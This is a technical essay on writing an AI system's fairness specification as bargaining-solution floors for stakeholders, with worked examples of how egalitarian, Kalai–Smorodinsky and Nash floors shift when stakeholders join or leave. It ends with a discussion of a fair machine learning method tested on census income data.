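A policy is a complete rule for how the system acts. Suppose each stakeholder gives every policy a score, and the default policy, which applies if the stakeholders can't agree, scores zero for everyone. The system may choose between policies by lottery, which gives each stakeholder an expected score. The specification contains one line per stakeholder, requiring that stakeholder's expected score to meet a floor set by a bargaining solution.

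This specification is much simpler than a real system would need, but it has a form that Dalrymple and colleagues allow. They mention linear inequalities between probabilities, and each floor is one because an expected score is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to keep optimizing. A system can meet a floor of 1/2 and stop, but it may never finish carrying out an instruction to raise someone's score as far as possible.

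A policy, unlike fuel or machine time, affects everyone at once. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, give the example of a town that must choose between two projects, each supported by half of the inhabitants. The solution is a lottery with equal probabilities. Everyone faces the same lottery, so two people who support the same project don't have to divide it between them.

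When a newcomer joins, "no new resources" means that the list of policies stays the same. If every policy gives the newcomer at least the default score, the incumbents have the same options as before, ignoring the newcomer's score. Population monotonicity then applies, and neither the egalitarian nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can raise an incumbent's floor. But if some policies give the newcomer less than the default score, and the newcomer can insist on at least that score, the incumbents lose options and the axiom no longer applies.

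Population monotonicity has a practical advantage here that it lacks in the division of goods. If no incumbent's floor rises, any policy that satisfied the old specification still meets all the incumbents' floors. The verifier can keep its old proofs and needs a new one only for the newcomer. This assumes that the world model's predictions for the incumbents stay the same, but they may change if the developers have to extend the model to predict how the system affects the newcomer.

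The examples that follow use invented scores. Their results are derivations, and nobody has obtained them by testing an AI system.

### A newcomer who agrees with an incumbent

Suppose policy 1 scores 1 for A and 0 for B, and policy 2 scores 0 for A and 1 for B. All three rules give each policy a probability of 1/2, so both floors are 1/2. C then joins with the same preferences as B.

| Rule | A | B | C |
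|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under the first two rules, the old policy already satisfies the new specification. Under the Nash solution, it fails, because B's floor has risen.

B gains because B and C split the price of the same policy and each gets its full benefit. This is easiest to see in Gul and Pesendorfer's version of the token market, where stakeholders buy probability and prices can differ between people. When C joins, A pays 3 tokens per unit of probability for policy 1, while B and C pay 1.5 each for policy 2. Either policy would bring in 3 tokens per unit, and the stakeholders can afford a probability of 1/3 for policy 1 and 2/3 for policy 2.

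Anyone who thinks the number of people on each side should count will welcome this result if C is a separate person with their own claim. But the scores would be the same if C were a subsidiary that B had set up. If B registers eight duplicates, A's floor under the Nash solution falls to 1/10. A can also register duplicates, and if A's side has j registered parties and B's side has k, policy 1 gets a probability of j/(j + k).

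Adding an exact duplicate of a stakeholder doesn't change the egalitarian solution, but adding someone who prefers the same policy and gives it a lower score can. Suppose C likes the same policy as B but scores it only 1/2. The equal floor is now 1/3, because policy 2 needs a probability of 2/3 to give C that much. A's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and B's rises to 2/3, just as they do under the Nash solution with an exact duplicate. If C scored policy 2 at 1/10, A would get only 1/11.

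This trick does not work against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. C's ideal score falls in the same proportion as its other scores, so the probabilities stay at 1/2. B can manipulate this rule only by adding a newcomer who objects to something.

### A newcomer with a veto

Suppose there are three policies, and C, who joins A and B, may insist on an expected score of at least zero.

| Policy | A | B | C |
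|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before C arrives, A and B have floors of 1/2 under all three rules. C's veto then limits the probability of policy 1 to 1/2. A can now get at most 3/4, from an equal lottery between policies 1 and 2. B can still get 1, and so can C.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction λ of these ideals. The scores of A and B always add up to 1, so (3/4)λ + λ = 1 and λ = 4/7. A's floor falls from 1/2 to 3/7, and B's rises from 1/2 to 4/7. The egalitarian solution keeps the floors at 1/2. The Nash solution also leaves A and B at 1/2, because policy 2 gives them the largest product of scores and gives C its ideal.

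The change under Kalai–Smorodinsky is hard to justify as a response to C's claim. If the system was already using policy 2, C had the best score it could get, so its claim required no change. Yet the new floors rule out policy 2. The system could satisfy them by using policy 3 a seventh of the time, which takes 1/14 from A, gives it to B and leaves C's score unchanged.

B gains more if C objects more strongly. If policy 1 scored −9 for C, its probability could be at most 1/10, A's ideal would fall to 0.55 and B's floor would rise to about 0.65. As the harm grows without limit, B's floor approaches 2/3. C therefore helps B by exaggerating the harm from a policy the system may never have used.

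This does not contradict Thomson's theorem, because C's veto removes some of the incumbents' options and the axiom does not cover that case. But the result depends on how one defines an ideal. Goel and Krishnaswamy define each party's ideal as its best outcome among only those lotteries that leave everybody at least as well off as at the disagreement point, so A's ideal falls here.

### Why the egalitarian floors cannot rise

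The egalitarian solution never raises an incumbent's floor when a newcomer joins, whether or not the newcomer has a veto, as long as the incumbents' scores and the default stay the same and nobody adds a policy.

The proof is the same as for population monotonicity. The lottery that gives everyone the new floor uses only old policies, so the incumbents could already have chosen it, and the new floor cannot exceed the old one. The proof does not require the incumbents to keep all their options, because a veto only removes lotteries and so cannot raise the highest equal floor.

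We can repair the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by measuring each stakeholder's ideal over all the policies, including those that harm somebody, and keeping it fixed when others join. The rule then gives everyone the largest possible equal fraction of a fixed number, so the same proof applies to that fraction. In the veto example, A's ideal stays at 1 and both incumbents keep floors of 1/2.

The drawback of the repaired rule is that it gives A credit for what A could have had at C's expense. Suppose policy 1 would be a catastrophe for C, so its probability must be practically zero. The repaired rule still gives A a floor of about 1/2, partly because A would score 1 under that policy. The original rule would give A about 1/3 and B about 2/3. People who think an option nobody may use should not affect the floors have a reason to prefer the original rule, despite how it reacts to vetoes.

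### Promised floors and delivered scores

As with B's machine time, what a stakeholder gets can rise while its floor falls. Suppose only policies 1 and 3 are available. Before C arrives, A and B again have 1/2 each. The table gives the floors after C arrives and the scores the system then delivers.

| Rule | Floors for A, B and C | Delivered to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
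| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2 |
| Nash | 0.21, 0.79, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.79, 0.58 |

Under the egalitarian solution, B's floor falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as the proof requires. But the only lottery that gives both A and C at least 1/3 uses policy 3 two thirds of the time, and policy 3 gives B a score of 1. B's delivered score therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so B has reason to support C's admission even though its floor is lower.

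When the parties divided machine time, someone could stop B from gaining by leaving a machine idle. With a policy, nobody can withhold the benefits from B alone. The developer could hold B to 1/2 only by returning to the default a quarter of the time, which would also lower A and C from 1/3 to 1/4 each. Assuming free disposal is harmless when we calculate floors, even though the system has no way to discard only B's gain.

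A can lose much more than the guarantees for arrivals without resources suggest, because those guarantees assume that the incumbents keep their options. If policy 1 scored −9 for C, its probability could not exceed 1/10, so A would get at most 1/10 under any rule that respects the veto.

Floors can also leave the system some freedom. With all three policies available, the egalitarian floors fix the scores of A and B at 1/2 each, but C can get anything between 1/2 and 1. Policy 2 gives C a score of 1, while a lottery that picks policies 1 and 3 with probability 1/4 each and policy 2 with probability 1/2 gives C only 1/2. Both satisfy the specification, so the choice between them depends on whatever else the developer has told the system to pursue, which may have nothing to do with fairness.

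### Arbitrary scores and a shifting default

The scores may come, for example, from a survey or a model trained on people's ratings, and one person's 7 out of 10 may mean something different from another's. The egalitarian solution needs a measure that the parties do not control, so a developer who uses it should decide how to measure scores before anyone applies to join. Otherwise a newcomer can gain by reporting low scores, as the duplicate who was hard to please did.

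*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against putting everyone's scores on a standard scale and maximizing their sum, because this can leave some parties worse off than if there had been no agreement. An AI system specified this way could harm a stakeholder who would have been better off without the system. Giving each stakeholder a floor at or above the default rules this out.

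That protection depends on the choice of default, which must cover both what the system does without an agreement and what everyone else would do. Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. But the consequences of doing nothing may depend on who is involved. Suppose A and B have 1/2 each, and C, who is content with every policy, joins. At the same time, the developer revises its forecast and concludes that under the default B would get 0.2 and A would still get zero. That leaves 0.8 to gain above the default. All three rules divide it equally between A and B, so A's floor falls to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.6.

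B's gain doesn't depend on C's preferences, and even the egalitarian solution can't prevent it. The developer could keep using the old default for the incumbents and make a new estimate only for the newcomer. But the old default may become inaccurate over time, and could leave a stakeholder with a floor below what it would have without the system.

A default that depends on the stakeholders' own actions creates a further difficulty. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* discusses a "threat point", where each party chooses its no-agreement action to strengthen its bargaining position, and shows that the Nash solution calculated from this point can be worse for some parties than an ordinary equilibrium without cooperation. If a specification used such a default, a newcomer could lower the incumbents' floors by making credible threats, before anyone had considered the newcomer's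 preferences.

### Removing a stakeholder

When a stakeholder leaves and gives up its claim, the egalitarian floors of those who remain can only stay the same or rise. This follows from reversing the proof for arrivals. The old proofs for the incumbents remain valid after an arrival, but after a removal the old policy may not meet floors that have risen.

In the example with only policies 1 and 3, removing C raises the floors of A and B from 1/3 to 1/2. The old lottery gives A only 1/3, so the system has to change. B's delivered score falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though its floor has risen. A would support C's removal and B would oppose it, the same division as over C's admission.

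The person removed may need more protection than those who stay. With all three policies available, C had a floor of at least 1/2 under every rule. Once C is removed, the system can meet the floors of 1/2 for A and B by alternating between policies 1 and 3, which gives C an expected score of zero without violating the specification. If the incumbents can vote to remove someone, they can free themselves from that person's floor.

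A developer could let C leave the negotiations but keep its floor as a permanent limit, much as a party to a division of goods might leave with its share. In the example with two policies, the egalitarian and Nash floors for A and B then do not change, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky floors do. C's floor of 1/2 limits A to at most 1/4, while B could still get 1, so giving each the same fraction of its ideal leaves A with 1/5 and B with 4/5. A loses a fifth of its floor because C stopped taking part, even though C keeps its full floor.

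### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in machine learning

The closest practical application is in fair machine learning. *Maximin Relative Improvement* considers a single model that makes predictions for several groups, such as men and women, when a different model would be best for each group. The groups are the stakeholders, the possible models are the policies, and the default is a baseline that predicts the same value for everyone. For each group, the method calculates how much a model reduces prediction error from the baseline, as a fraction of the largest reduction any model could achieve for that group. It then chooses the model with the highest minimum fraction across groups. With two groups, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

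The experiments use American census data from 2018 to predict the incomes of full-time workers. They cover all 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex and by race) and four possible predictors, for 400 combinations in total. The two groups usually differ in how much they can gain. Their potential gains are within about 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of the combinations, and one group can gain more than twice as much as the other in 26 per cent.

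In North Dakota, knowing a worker's age can reduce prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The relative method gives both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement. The paper compares this with minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best model. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement, but it makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, by 74 per cent of what that group could have gained. In Hawaii, where age is more informative for white workers, minimax regret gives them 78 per cent and non-white workers 24 per cent.

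These figures are a strong argument against minimax regret, but that method corresponds to equal sacrifices, not to the egalitarian solution. The egalitarian solution equalizes gains, so it could never leave anyone below the baseline. Its drawback in North Dakota would be that white workers have so little to gain that the common floor could be at most about a tenth of the possible improvement for non-white workers. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a given reduction in error matters equally to both groups. The paper accepts that someone who cares more about strong monotonicity than about scale invariance should choose the egalitarian solution.

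These experiments use fixed groups, so they do not test what happens when a group joins or leaves. Part of the answer follows from the method's definition. A group's ideal is its best result from any model, even one that makes predictions for other groups worse than the baseline. With ideals defined this way, the method is the repaired version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so adding a group cannot raise the fraction that every group is sure to get.

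An existing group's actual gain can still rise. Suppose that an extra year of education raises income by 1 unit in the first group and 3 units in the second, and a single model must use one figure for everyone. Under squared error, a model that uses θ gives a group with true figure β the fraction 1 − (θ − β)²/β² of its possible improvement over a baseline of zero. The method chooses θ = 1.5, which gives both groups 75 per cent.

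A third group, whose true figure is 5, now joins. The method raises θ to about 1.67, which gives the first and third groups 56 per cent each. The second group gets 80 per cent, because the new θ is closer to its own figure. The second group's floor has fallen from 75 to 56 per cent, but its delivered improvement has risen by 5 percentage points, while the first group's has fallen.

The calculation holds the baseline fixed at zero. *Maximin Relative Improvement* requires the baseline to be settled before the bargaining starts, and notes that a different baseline defines a different problem. A common baseline is the average outcome, and if that average covers all the groups, it moves when one joins. Suppose two groups of equal size have average outcomes of 0 and 2, so the baseline prediction is 1 and misses each group's average by 1. A third group of the same size with an average of 4 moves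 the baseline to 2, which misses the first group's average by 2 and matches the second group's exactly. The first group now appears to have more to gain and the second less, although neither has changed.

The paper also proposes using the method to evaluate language models on several benchmarks at once, treating each benchmark as a group. Adding a benchmark would then have the same effects as adding a group. With a fixed baseline, the fraction guaranteed on every benchmark could not rise, but the chosen model might do better on some of the old benchmarks and worse on others.
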